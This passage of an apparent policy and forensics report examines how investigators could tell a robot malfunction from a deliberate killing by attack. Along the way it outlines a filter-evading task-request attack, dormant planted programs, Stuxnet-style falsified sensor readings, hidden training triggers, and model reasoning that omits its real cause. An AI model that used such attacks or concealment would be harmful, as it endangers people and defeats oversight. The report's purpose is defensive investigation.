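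These records contain little detail, which is a larger problem for anyone looking for deliberate harm. Layne could sort deaths by the type of robot, whether it was fixed or mobile, and whether someone was maintaining it, but not by what had made it move. Even the type of robot was missing from 9 of the 19 descriptions before 2005.

Injury records can also lack the detail needed to establish a cause. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, one of which led to death benefits. The descriptions were one to three sentences long, and in about a third of the claims reviewers could not tell whether the robot had been powered. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of severe injuries reported to OSHA, also calls for more structured and detailed accounts. Agencies could start by recording the robot's software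 version and whether anyone saved its logs.

### An investigation at home

Suppose a neighbour finds someone dead in a private house with a humanoid standing nearby. Paramedics and police arrive, and a coroner or medical examiner examines the body. A workplace agency would normally be involved only if someone was working there, such as a paid carer. The police can seize the robot with a warrant, but much of its data may be on the maker's servers in another country, where the warrant has no direct force. To get that data, they would need the maker's cooperation or help from that country's authorities.

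In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues considered who would investigate such cases in Britain. A care home could report an accident to the health and social care regulator or the workplace safety agency, but they doubted that either had the necessary expertise. For a robot in a private home, they concluded that the only option was to contact the maker. This is awkward if a security failure by the maker might have caused the death.

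They also worked through a fictional investigation. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and the robot that should call for help wanders about instead. Investigators photograph the flat and interview Rose, her neighbour, the paramedics and the cleaner. They then read 24 hours of the robot's records, which show that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. The cleaner's disinfectant had probably also damaged its sensors.

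The team connects these facts using why-because analysis. For each pair of events, it asks whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If not, the earlier event is a cause, and the team adds it to a diagram that runs back from the accident. Rose would not have fallen if she had not climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard, so the robot did not cause her fall. But the robot could have detected the fall if its connection had been working.

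The method could uncover an attack if investigators kept asking what caused each failure. In Rose's case, the team treats the lost connection as a technical failure and recommends a backup, but someone jamming the signal could leave much the same records. The proposed investigation team has no computer-security specialist. It includes a senior manager from the accident site and a senior engineer from the robot's maker, either of whom might be a suspect if the death was deliberate. They should help the investigators interpret the evidence but not control it.

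### What a humanoid could hold

A humanoid has more sensors than most machines at a death scene. It could hold, or share with other computers, the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | Where it may be | How investigators could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands and readings | Whether the arm followed its commands, and how fast it moved | The robot | New readings overwrite old ones |
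| Camera and sound recordings | Where people stood, what they said, and any text in view | The robot or the maker's servers | The robot may never have saved them |
| Inputs and outputs of the AI model | Whether a request, a sign or the model's own plan led to the movement | The robot or a cloud service | The model's working memory clears |
| Software versions | Whether the robot was running genuine software | The robot and the maker's update servers | An update replaces the software |
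| Logins and network connections | Whether a stranger had access | The robot, the router and the cloud | An intruder deletes them |
| Remote operator sessions | Who was controlling the robot | The maker or the operator's employer | The company deletes old records |

Makers have published little about which of these records they keep, or for how long. The Unitree G1 is the best documented because outsiders have examined it. It sends status reports to its maker every five minutes, which would almost always miss a blow lasting a fraction of a second. Alias Robotics found sound, video and the history of conversations with the AI among the data moving through the robot's internal network. But data can pass through a network without any program saving them, and there appears to be no published retention period for either the G1 or Unitree's servers.

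Investigators would also have to collect data from outside the robot. *Forensic Investigation of Humanoid Social Robot*, a study of the home robot Zenbo, points out that a full trail of data has to come from several devices and locations. In a home, these would include the owner's phone, the router and any smart speaker. The phone might show that the owner was asleep when someone used the owner's account to give the robot an order.

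The first few minutes at the scene matter because a robot that keeps working may overwrite its records. In the first known US robot death, in 1979, the machine kept working for 30 minutes before anyone found the victim, according to Layne. Switching a humanoid off clears its working memory, but leaving it online lets an intruder or a routine update change its stored data. A reasonable compromise would be to support the robot so it can't fall, cut power to its motors but not its computers, block its radio signals, and copy the data before shutting it down. Police would need the maker's instructions to do this safely.

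### Finding out what the AI model did

Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to explain why an AI model chose a movement. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that what investigators can conclude depends mainly on what they can access. The company that trained the model can examine its internal settings and training data. A robot maker that rents the model has the instructions it sent and the replies it received. The police may start with only the robot's visible behaviour, and there is no standard procedure for getting the rest from the model's provider.

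Investigators can give the same model the same camera images and request again to see whether it produces the fatal movement. This requires the exact version that was running, and providers sometimes change a model without telling anyone. Many models' output is also partly random, so the test must be repeated. If the model produced the fatal movement in 40 of 100 reruns, an AI error would be a plausible explanation, though intrusion would still be possible. If it never did, investigators would have good reason to look for altered data or a command from elsewhere.

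Researchers are still working out what to look for. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, listed traces that AI systems leave and found that many have no established method of analysis. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a computer, and grouped its traces into four categories: the agent's model and identity, its stored knowledge, its communications and its actions. The same categories would suit a humanoid. For example, a false note in its stored knowledge could explain a movement that its recent conversations do not.

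### The Uber inquiry

Investigators can learn a lot from good records of what a machine did. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes and some road crashes, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had done.

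The timeline in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* begins 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car first detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected the danger, but it was designed to delay braking for one second in case the alarm was false. It began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact.

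Fortune (2019) reports that the NTSB released more than 400 pages of evidence, which showed that the software was not designed to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Video from inside the car was important evidence of her distraction, which a log of the software's decisions would not have shown.

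A death involving a humanoid would probably be harder to investigate than the Uber crash. Uber's car was a test vehicle, so its developers had good reasons to record a lot of data. Its software also labelled each object, which let investigators trace its mistakes in words, whereas a VLA may leave no such labels. The NTSB has the legal power and experience to investigate such crashes, but no agency yet has comparable experience with household robots.

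In the Tempe inquiry, the NTSB had to determine why Uber's software failed to stop the car. After a suspicious death involving a robot, investigators would first have to establish whether the robot's commands came from the maker's software.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously log what the robot senses and what its internal systems are doing. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft open standard for it, covering sensors, motors and control decisions. The recorder could be a separate device or software.

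A 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues lists what a robot's data recorder would save, using the social robot Pepper as an example. The recorder would save samples of camera images and sound, touches on the screen, motor commands, joint positions, the robot's speech, battery level, internet connection and location. It would also save the AI's main decisions and the speech software's transcript of what people said. If someone told a humanoid to swing its arm, investigators could compare the words spoken, the robot's interpretation of them and the resulting movement.

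Such a recorder would be very useful after an accident, but it needs additions to deal with intruders. The Pepper list includes whether the robot was online, but not who logged in, which software version was running or whether a remote operator was in control. A separate device that prevents changes to old records would also be much safer than software that an intruder with root access could reach.

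What investigators can learn also depends on how long a recorder keeps its data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours and some car recorders only 30 seconds, after which new data replace the old. Researchers have put dormant programs on Unitree's Go2, which shows that an intruder could plant a program weeks before it injures anyone. A recorder that kept a day of data would capture the injury but would already have overwritten any record of the break-in. Video takes up a lot of space, but records of logins and software changes are small enough to keep for years.

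IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, could also improve the evidence. It sets levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators. A hospital or care home could require a certain level before buying a humanoid. Legal duties to keep logs would cover more robots, because makers and buyers can choose not to use the standard.

### What the staged accidents found

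Winfield and colleagues tested their ideas by staging accidents for volunteers to investigate. RoboTIPS, the British project behind the trials, ran the first full trial in July 2022 with a Pepper acting as a care robot. Two investigators, one expert in accident investigation and one in robot safety, examined the scene, questioned witnesses and read the recorder's data. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident.

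The second trial, in June 2023, is the most relevant to deliberate harm. It concerned a girl's attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour had changed, partly because of a software virus. The team staged only the investigation, to avoid distressing a child. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used witness statements and recorder data to find out why the robot misbehaved. The result is encouraging, but the project does not report that the virus deleted or forged any records, which a skilled intruder might do.

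*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed results. Volunteers acted out a scene in which Paul, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike. Mike falls and accuses Paul of using the machine's strength to push him on purpose. Later, while Paul is working alone, the exoskeleton stops responding and a box falls on his face. The organisers had planned a power failure but did not tell the investigators.

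In the trial, the investigators identified the power failure with high confidence, because every reading in the recorder dropped to zero. They could not determine whether Paul had deliberately pushed Mike, as alleged. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped it from capturing the signals from Paul's muscles.

Besides the missing muscle data, the recorder's low sampling rate may also have been a problem. It took a set of 12 readings once a second, so a quick shove could happen between sets and go unrecorded. A humanoid's recorder should save movements at close to the rate of its joint controllers, 100 to 1,000 times a second, at least for the minutes around a collision.

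The zeros were also not conclusive evidence of a power loss, because a broken recorder could produce them too. The paper calls them "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later recommends adding a regular signal that shows the robot is working, to address this problem. An intruder might create similar confusion by blocking the recorder's Bluetooth link. The added signal would help with ordinary faults, but investigators would need a way to check that it was genuine.

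The two investigators found the data hard to interpret and wished their team had included an exoskeleton expert. They also thought they should have read the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in this, because data can be persuasive while covering only part of what happened. A sensible compromise would be to take short witness statements first, read the data, and then interview the witnesses again.

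The three trials show that investigators can use such a recorder, but they do not show how much it helps, because nobody investigated the same accidents without one.

### When would anyone look for an intrusion?

Investigators would have good reason to look for an intrusion if the robot made a movement that no request or plan explains, if its records stop just before the death, or if someone had threatened the victim. An unfamiliar login or a similar incident with another robot of the same model would also be suspicious. But some of these clues appear only after a specialist has examined the data, so investigators who wait for them might never look for an intrusion at all. Whenever a humanoid might have played a part in a death, it would be safer to preserve the evidence first and decide later how much to analyse.

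The specialist could begin by comparing the robot's files with the maker's official copy. Any difference might be the result of tampering or of a repair. Matching files would not rule out an attack, since an intruder can send harmful commands through genuine software. The specialist would then match the commands the robot received against logins, app requests and operator sessions, preferably using copies of these records stored outside the robot.

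Existing tools can find at least some tampering. *CAI* (2025) describes an AI agent that examined a MiR-100, a wheeled industrial robot, and found evidence that an attacker had disabled its protective stop zones. Investigators of a real death would still need login records to tell whether the zones were turned off by an attacker or by a technician trying to finish a job.

Nobody appears to have tested whether investigators can make this distinction with a humanoid. Researchers could stage the same collision between a humanoid and a crash-test dummy three times, causing it once through a software fault, once through an authorised user's command and once through an intruder who deletes the robot's logs. Separate teams would investigate each collision without knowing the cause. The results would show how often the teams identify the right cause and which records they need.

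## Could a deliberate killing be recorded as a software fault?

An official record could list a deliberate killing by robot as a software fault, although there is no known case. Many such killings would probably still be discovered, because someone had an obvious motive or because the maker's servers kept the command. The risk of a wrong record is greatest when the death looks like an accident and nobody examines the robot's computers.

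The argument rests on four premises:

1. Robots often go wrong by themselves and attacks on them are rare, so investigators expect a fault.
2. Few investigators test for an intrusion.
3. Some deliberate causes leave little trace in the robot.
4. The maker often holds the best evidence and has interests of its own.

Together they make a wrong record possible, but they can't show that one exists or how many there might be.

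Nobody appears to have published the whole argument about humanoids, though several writers have made parts of it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on drones, robots and crime on 8 December 2025 (Riehle, 2026, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*). It warns that humanoids could make it "more difficult to distinguish between intentional and accidental behavior" (quoted in Tangermann, *Police Warn of Robot Crime Wave*). It also includes an imagined case in which a police officer has to decide whether a driverless car crashed because of a cyberattack or a malfunction. These are scenarios for 2035, not findings from real cases.

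Bao and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmless-looking requests can defeat a safety filter. They write that such attacks are "difficult to detect or attribute", though they were describing collisions and falls in a hospital, not killings.

### Why investigators expect a fault

When someone dies in an incident with a robot, a fault is usually the right guess. Suppose there were 100 such deaths, 96 caused by faults and four deliberate. An investigator who recorded every death as a fault would be right in 96 cases and would miss all four killings.

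Public discussion often leaves out attacks too. ScienceAlert's *Viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions* treats human error and mechanical malfunction as the two possibilities to settle before discussing liability. The World Economic Forum (2022) more usefully says that investigators must look at all potential causes. It adds that "robots don't have motives", but the person who sent the robot's commands may well have one.

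Stuxnet, malware that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known sabotage of machines that were already breaking. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders of an old and unreliable design. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), Iran accepted constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed. A protection system kept the plant running despite the broken ones, so a few failures on a control-room screen looked normal.

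Langner, who analysed Stuxnet's code, concludes that the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and exasperate the engineers rather than cause a sudden mass failure, which would have been fairly easy to diagnose afterwards. An early version raised the gas pressure while feeding the plant's software and screens a 21-second loop of normal readings.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, point out that this exceeded the usual rate of breakage. Observers had often blamed trouble with these machines on mechanical or operational problems, but Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a possible cause. Langner warns that the 2009 problems could have had a completely different cause.

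Stuxnet is weaker evidence for an untraceable attack than its reputation suggests. By 2009 the attackers had switched to a cruder version, which changed the centrifuges' speed and did not replay old readings. Langner thinks experienced engineers would eventually have caught it with ordinary diagnostic tools, and that staff might have heard the machines slow down. In 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus came across the malware on a computer, which showed that examining the software could reveal the attack.

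Stuxnet is a poor comparison for a robot in a home for two reasons. Natanz could lose a centrifuge without an inquiry, but a death always gets some official attention. Stuxnet also took the resources of a state, and Langner infers that its creators tested it on working centrifuges with real uranium gas. In his view, the idea of attacking an American enrichment plant and passing the damage off as random failure is "quite silly". A closer parallel would be a humanoid that falls so often that its owners have stopped reporting the falls.

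Investigators may also stop too early if they find a real fault. In the why-because analysis described in the previous section, they check whether the injury would still have happened without a given event. Suppose a worn joint was about to drop the robot's arm on someone at the moment an intruder ordered the same movement. Without either one, the other would still have injured the person, so by this test neither was a cause.

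*AUDITA* (2026), which sets out a method for dividing responsibility among several AI agents, assigns half the responsibility to each of two causes when either alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Its scenarios draw on 42 public records of robot accidents from 1984 to 2024. In every accident with several failures, the failures had to combine to cause the harm. Cases with two sufficient causes may be that rare, or investigators may stop looking once they find one.

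Nobody knows what share of robot injuries result from attacks, because nobody has examined a representative sample. A safety agency could estimate the share by selecting one in 20 robot injuries at random and doing a full security examination of each, even if nothing looked suspicious.

### Whether anyone tests for an intrusion

Triton is the clearest case of an attack that people first treated as an equipment problem. In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. The French company Schneider Electric sells these controllers under the name Triconex. A Canadian government alert of 21 December 2017, now on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website, described malware written specifically for them.

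The plant recognised the attack in August, after six controllers shut down. Julian Gutmanis, who helped with the response, told a security conference in 2019 that one controller had already failed on a Saturday evening in June. According to his account in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider collected logs, checked the machine and attributed the June shutdown to a mechanical failure. The attackers remained in the network for two more months.

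Schneider disputes this. It says it was not on site in June, and that the plant removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California without suspecting an attack. Disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so Schneider could not tell whether an attack had occurred. It found no fault in the components and returned them.

The accounts disagree about who was responsible, but in both, the plant resumed normal operation without anyone testing for an intrusion. If Schneider is right, the June event should have been recorded as "unexplained". A laboratory test that finds nothing wrong with the parts makes a fault less likely, and that result should have prompted someone to consider other causes. The same reasoning applies when a humanoid passes every hardware test after a death.

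Some of the best clues in August came from outside the safety controllers. Investigators found remote logins to the engineers' computers from the office network, and the plant's antivirus software had already flagged a hacking tool. An examiner who inspected only the robot after a death would miss such evidence.

Triton is an imperfect guide to how a deliberate killing would be recorded. Nobody was hurt in June, so there was no police inquiry. The attackers probably shut the plant down by mistake, and a Schneider employee quoted in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* thought the malware would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They were discovered because they stayed and caused a second shutdown, while someone who wants to kill one person might attack only once. The plant also had engineers, firewalls and antivirus software, while few homes have anyone monitoring the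 network.

Police are poorly prepared to investigate these cases. Riehle reports that Europol found a gap between the threat from unmanned systems and police ability to counter it, including in training and data sharing. There seem to be no figures on how many investigations of robot-related deaths have included a security examination. Agencies could collect these figures by adding one line to each accident report, stating whether anyone tested for an intrusion and which devices they examined.

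### When every command was legitimate

The attack that Bao and colleagues describe would defeat some of the usual checks. The attacker uses the same menu of tasks as everyone else, the robot's software is genuine, and its sensor readings are accurate. Investigators who compared the robot's files with the maker's official copy would find no difference.

If the robot keeps a list of its tasks, the extra request should still appear there. Investigators could then use the paper's definition of a successful attack as a test. They would run the original task alone in a simulator, then again with the extra request inserted before it. If the robot collides only in the second run, the request contributed to the collision.

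That result would not show the requester's intent, because randomly chosen requests also caused some of the failures in Bao and colleagues' trials.

Evidence of intent would more likely come from the attacker's preparations. Bao and colleagues expect an attacker to rehearse in a simulation or a physical replica of the room. The police could look for simulation files, earlier visits to the room and the purchase of an identical robot. Makers can help by saving every task request with its account and time, including requests that the robot cancelled or postponed.

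Bao and colleagues did not test whether investigators could recognise their attack. A laboratory could test this by giving examiners records of several collisions, some that followed a chosen request and others a random one, and asking them to tell the two kinds apart.

### When the maker holds the evidence

A maker may know more about a death than the police do and have good reasons to keep quiet. It can also be wrong about its own product for a long time, as happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), responded.

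| Overdose | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Engineers told the hospital's physicist that the failure he suspected was not possible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | AECL blamed a small position switch, although it could not reproduce the failure |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | In February 1986 AECL wrote that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents |
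| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | AECL again ruled out an overdose and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | A software problem finally came to light |

No one identified a software error for about ten months, by which time there had been five overdoses. After the Hamilton accident, AECL had changed the switch and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, while admitting to the US regulator that it was not sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, in which case the early record for that patient listed the wrong fault.

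AECL's safety analysis had made the error harder to see because it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but left out programming errors. A robot maker could make the same mistake by analysing only parts that wear out and ignoring attackers.

Hospitals also could not easily share information about accidents. The other users did not know about the Marietta accident at the time, and the hospital there had no paper record of the dose because the machine's treatment printout was switched off. Only eleven machines were installed, so hospitals might have noticed the pattern much sooner if they had kept one shared list of unexplained injuries.

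The comparison with a deliberate killing is loose, because nobody attacked the Therac-25. After the Marietta, Yakima and first Tyler overdoses, AECL denied that its machine could have been responsible. A robot maker would find that difficult if a camera had filmed the blow. Calling a death a fault also isn't always in the maker's interest. A fault suggests a defective product, so the maker might prefer to blame the owner or a hacker. But if the hacker used a flaw shared by 10,000 robots, the maker might prefer to blame an isolated fault that it has already corrected. This weakens the fourth premise, because the maker could be biased towards either explanation.

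Police could reduce the problem by having an independent laboratory copy the maker's data before the maker analyses it. The maker's engineers could then explain the data without being the only people who had seen the original.

Leveson and Turner report that the eventual repair to the Therac-25 included a separate circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerously strong pulse, whether a broken part or a software error produced it. The older Therac-20 had related software errors, but its hardware safety locks prevented any injuries.

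### An illustrative calculation

An example with made-up numbers shows how easily several killings could go unnoticed. Suppose robots are used to kill four people in separate incidents. Investigators carry out a security examination in one case in four, and the examination finds a trace of the attack half the time.

The chance of discovering any one killing is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance of missing it is 87.5%. If the cases are independent, the chance of missing all four is

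0.875⁴ ≈ 0.59

There is therefore about a 59% chance that the record shows no attack, even though there were four.

| Cases with a security examination | Examinations that find the trace | Chance that the record shows no attack |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | Half | 59% |
| One in four | All | 32% |
| Half | Half | 32% |
| All | Half | 6% |

Better tools have limited value if investigators rarely use them. If only one case in four received a perfect examination, there would still be a 32% chance of missing all four killings. An ordinary examination in every case would reduce that chance to 6%.

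The cases might not be independent. If all four deaths happened in a country with a one-in-four chance of examining every robot death and a three-in-four chance of examining none, the chance of an empty record rises to about 77%. Once investigators found one attack, though, they would probably reopen similar cases, which would lower the chance of missing the rest.

The example also shows roughly how much evidence an empty record provides. If there had been no killings, and examiners never raised false alarms, the record would certainly be empty. If there had been four, it would be empty 59% of the time. An empty record is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely with no killings as with four. This is slight evidence that nobody has used a robot to kill, and most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the small number of humanoids in homes.

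The calculation includes only the security examination. A witness, a threatening message or a confession could also expose a killing, even if nobody examined the robot.

### How a killing could still come to light

A killer who uses a robot may leave more evidence than one who uses a knife. The robot may have filmed the victim, the cloud service may have stored the command, and the app may have recorded which account and phone were used. An intruder who controls only the robot can't delete copies that have already reached the maker. How much these records help investigators depends on what makers keep. Makers could clarify this by publishing how long they store each type of record.

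Makers can also compare the robot with the rest of its fleet. If 10,000 robots run the same software and each hands over ten objects a day, they complete three million handovers in 30 days. If a software fault caused a violent swing once every million handovers on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5%. A maker that found no other violent swing would have good reason to doubt that an ordinary software fault had caused the death.

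The comparison is weaker for faults that depend on unusual conditions, such as a worn gearbox or a particular kitchen. It also can't reveal misuse of a normal function, because a routine like the kick that hit the boy in Xinjiang would look the same on every G1, regardless of who started it or why.

The replay test from the previous section would also help, especially if investigators compared the commands it produces with those that reached the motors. If repeated runs all produce commands for a gentle handover but the motor log records a full-speed swing, something probably changed the command before it reached the motors.

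This test can fail when the recorded readings are false. The early version of Stuxnet gave the plant's legitimate program false readings, and replaying them would have shown the program working properly. Investigators therefore need at least one source that the robot does not control, such as a home security camera or an event recorder with its own sensors.

Ordinary police work may be the best protection against a deliberate killing being recorded as a software fault. After the alleged sexual assault by a humanoid in Cologne, police seized the robot and the phones of two young men, whom they treated as suspects but had not charged, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). A spokesman called the case "new territory for us", but police were already examining whether the robot's movements had been programmed beforehand or controlled live.

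That case was unusually easy to recognise, because the two suspects were with the robot in a busy street and reportedly streamed the incident online. A death in a private house might leave no such clues. Detectives could still ask who had access to the robot, who had quarrelled with the victim and who stood to gain, and a suspicious answer would justify examining the computers.

They should also keep the robot intact. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use* includes advice to recover a drone as intact as possible, because its data can help show what it was doing and who controlled it. The memory lost after the June shutdown at the Saudi plant is a further reason to keep the robot's computers powered until someone has copied their data.

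This evidence makes an undetected killing much less likely in a rich country with a cooperative maker and a clear suspect. It helps less if the robot's maker has gone out of business, or if the victim was old and ill and the death surprised nobody. Researchers could measure how much the evidence helps by staging the same incident twice, giving one team of detectives only the robot and the other team the robot, cloud records, phones and witness statements.

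### Blaming hackers for a fault

Hackers could also be wrongly blamed for an injury. A maker could blame them to avoid admitting a defect, and an owner who gave a dangerous order could claim that someone had stolen the account. Neither appears to have been documented with a humanoid. The temptation to make such claims will grow as the public hears more about robot hacking.

Known security flaws would make a claim that someone hijacked the robot sound plausible. If the robot had the Bluetooth flaw described in UniBLEed, a stranger nearby could have taken control of it, but the flaw doesn't show that anyone did. Investigators need positive evidence, such as an unfamiliar login, an altered file, or a command that didn't come from the robot's own software.

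Investigators who find a real intrusion still have to connect the intruder to the movement that killed the person, because the intrusion may have had nothing to do with the death. Someone might have broken into the robot months earlier to watch through its cameras, and a gearbox might then have failed. *AUDITA* includes a similar test case, in which one agent skipped a required review but had no effect on the outcome and so scores zero.

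Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that every list of possible causes include the "null hypothesis" that the AI system worked as built and produced a harmful result without an attack. They also advise treating forensic test results as indicators rather than automatic proof.

When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. In the invented example above, four of 100 deaths were deliberate. If all four were intrusions and investigators examined every case, examinations that detect half of real intrusions would find two. If they also wrongly reported an intrusion in 5% of the other 96 cases, they would produce about five false alarms. Fewer than a third of the reported intrusions would be real, so a second laboratory should check any finding that could send someone to prison.

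Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for examinations of humanoids. The staged collisions proposed in the previous section could provide one if some of the robots had both an ordinary fault and an old, harmless intrusion. Investigators could then count how often examiners blamed the intruder for collisions that the fault caused.

### When nobody gave the order

A harmful choice by the AI model itself is the hardest cause to separate from the others. The robot's parts would work, its login records would show no break-in, and nobody would have asked for violence. An investigator might call this a fault because no better category exists. But a trigger someone hid in the model during training could leave the same evidence.

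The best way to tell a deliberate killing from a software fault is to examine the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that an investigator with full access can compare the model's internal settings with a known good copy, test for hidden triggers, and trace the behaviour back to particular training examples. If the settings match the maker's copy, the model hasn't changed since the maker saved that copy, but someone could have corrupted the training data before then.

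Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models may also be unable to explain a particular death. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a position paper about robot models, argues that existing methods mainly show which concepts a model has learned in general. Investigators need to know which part of the model caused a specific movement. The paper proposes replaying the incident in a simulator that gives the same result every time, so that investigators can change one component and see whether the movement still happens.

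This proposal assumes that an accurate replay is possible. A simulator would have to reproduce the person's movements, the friction of the floor and any randomness in the model's output. Researchers could test the method by planting known errors in robots and counting how often it identifies the right component.

Investigators can also remove the last request, then any text in view, then any saved notes, and run the model many times after each change. If the dangerous movement stops when a note on the wall is removed, the note probably caused it. If the movement continues after every change, the cause is more likely the model's training, and investigators have to turn to the company that trained it.

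The model's written reasoning may help investigators, but it can leave out something that influenced the decision, as the sorting experiments with paper notes suggested. It may also give a reason that had little effect on the movement. Investigators should check a stated reason like any other possible cause, by removing it and running the model again.

More robots may soon take orders from software agents, AI programs that act on someone's behalf. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes unintended harm by an agent from harm that its operator wanted, and points out that the victim often sees the agent's behaviour but not the account behind it. If an agent gave a robot a lethal command, the police would have to find the agent's owner before they could ask what the owner had intended. This could be easier if the robot saved a verified identifier for every agent that sends it a command, along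 with the name of the company that can match the identifier to a person.

Some deaths will remain unexplained after all these tests, so official forms should include an option such as "cause of movement not established". If the only choices are attack and malfunction, investigators who find no proof of an attack will tend to choose malfunction, and researchers who later count the deaths could not tell that the investigators had been unsure.

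## What must makers record and report, and who is liable?

European law will soon require many robots to keep evidence of tampering, and makers already have to report flaws that attackers exploit. The United States has no equivalent duties for home robots and relies on general accident reports, lawsuits, and a July 2026 listing that keeps most new foreign-made robots off the market. In both places, a maker that didn't fix a known flaw could have to pay for a death caused by a hacker. Whether the death is recorded as a fault or an attack can affect how much the maker pays and whether other owners are warned.

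### Evidence of tampering

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. The machine's control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

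The regulation requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software to be kept for five years after each upload. For machines whose behaviour can change through learning, records of how safety software made its decisions must be kept for one year. Under either period, the records would go back far enough to cover the time when an intruder planted a program weeks before an injury.

These records have gaps, though. The one-year rule covers safety functions, such as detecting a person in the way, and might not cover the conversation that led the robot to pick up a knife. The provisions don't explicitly require the evidence to identify who intervened, or the machine to store it where an intruder with root access can't delete it. Both logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine meets the rules, so it is unclear whether police or a bereaved family could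 use them. The European Commission could settle this in guidance.

These duties might not apply to home robots at all. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but it is unclear whether it is a "household appliance". A factory might therefore have better evidence about its robot than a family has about the same model.

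In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the Commission to delay the tampering and five-year log requirements because the technical standards were not ready. There is no sign that the Commission agreed. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, still gave January 2027 as the starting date in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (August 2026).

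### Reports to European authorities

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products, has required makers to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. A maker must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users. The duty also covers robots bought before the law existed.

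A maker has to report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the owner's permission. Unitree would not have had to report UniBLEed, a pair of flaws in its G1, when they were published, because no criminal is known to have used them. This rule also would not require a maker to report a death that nobody had examined for an intrusion.

The General Product Safety Regulation covers deaths whatever their cause. Since December 2024, a manufacturer that learns of a death or serious injury from one of its consumer products has had to notify the country where it happened without undue delay. The notification would create a record of a fatal accident at home, but the manufacturer has to describe the circumstances only as far as it knows them.

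Article 73 of the AI Act would do more to preserve evidence. The provider of a high-risk AI system must report a death within 10 days. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. That would discourage a maker from updating the AI model before investigators could copy it.

For now, Article 73 does not apply to robots that count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A briefing by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists serious-incident reporting among the duties that the new requirements must reflect. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's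 workers* objects that the change leaves a temporary gap in the rules for AI that performs safety functions.

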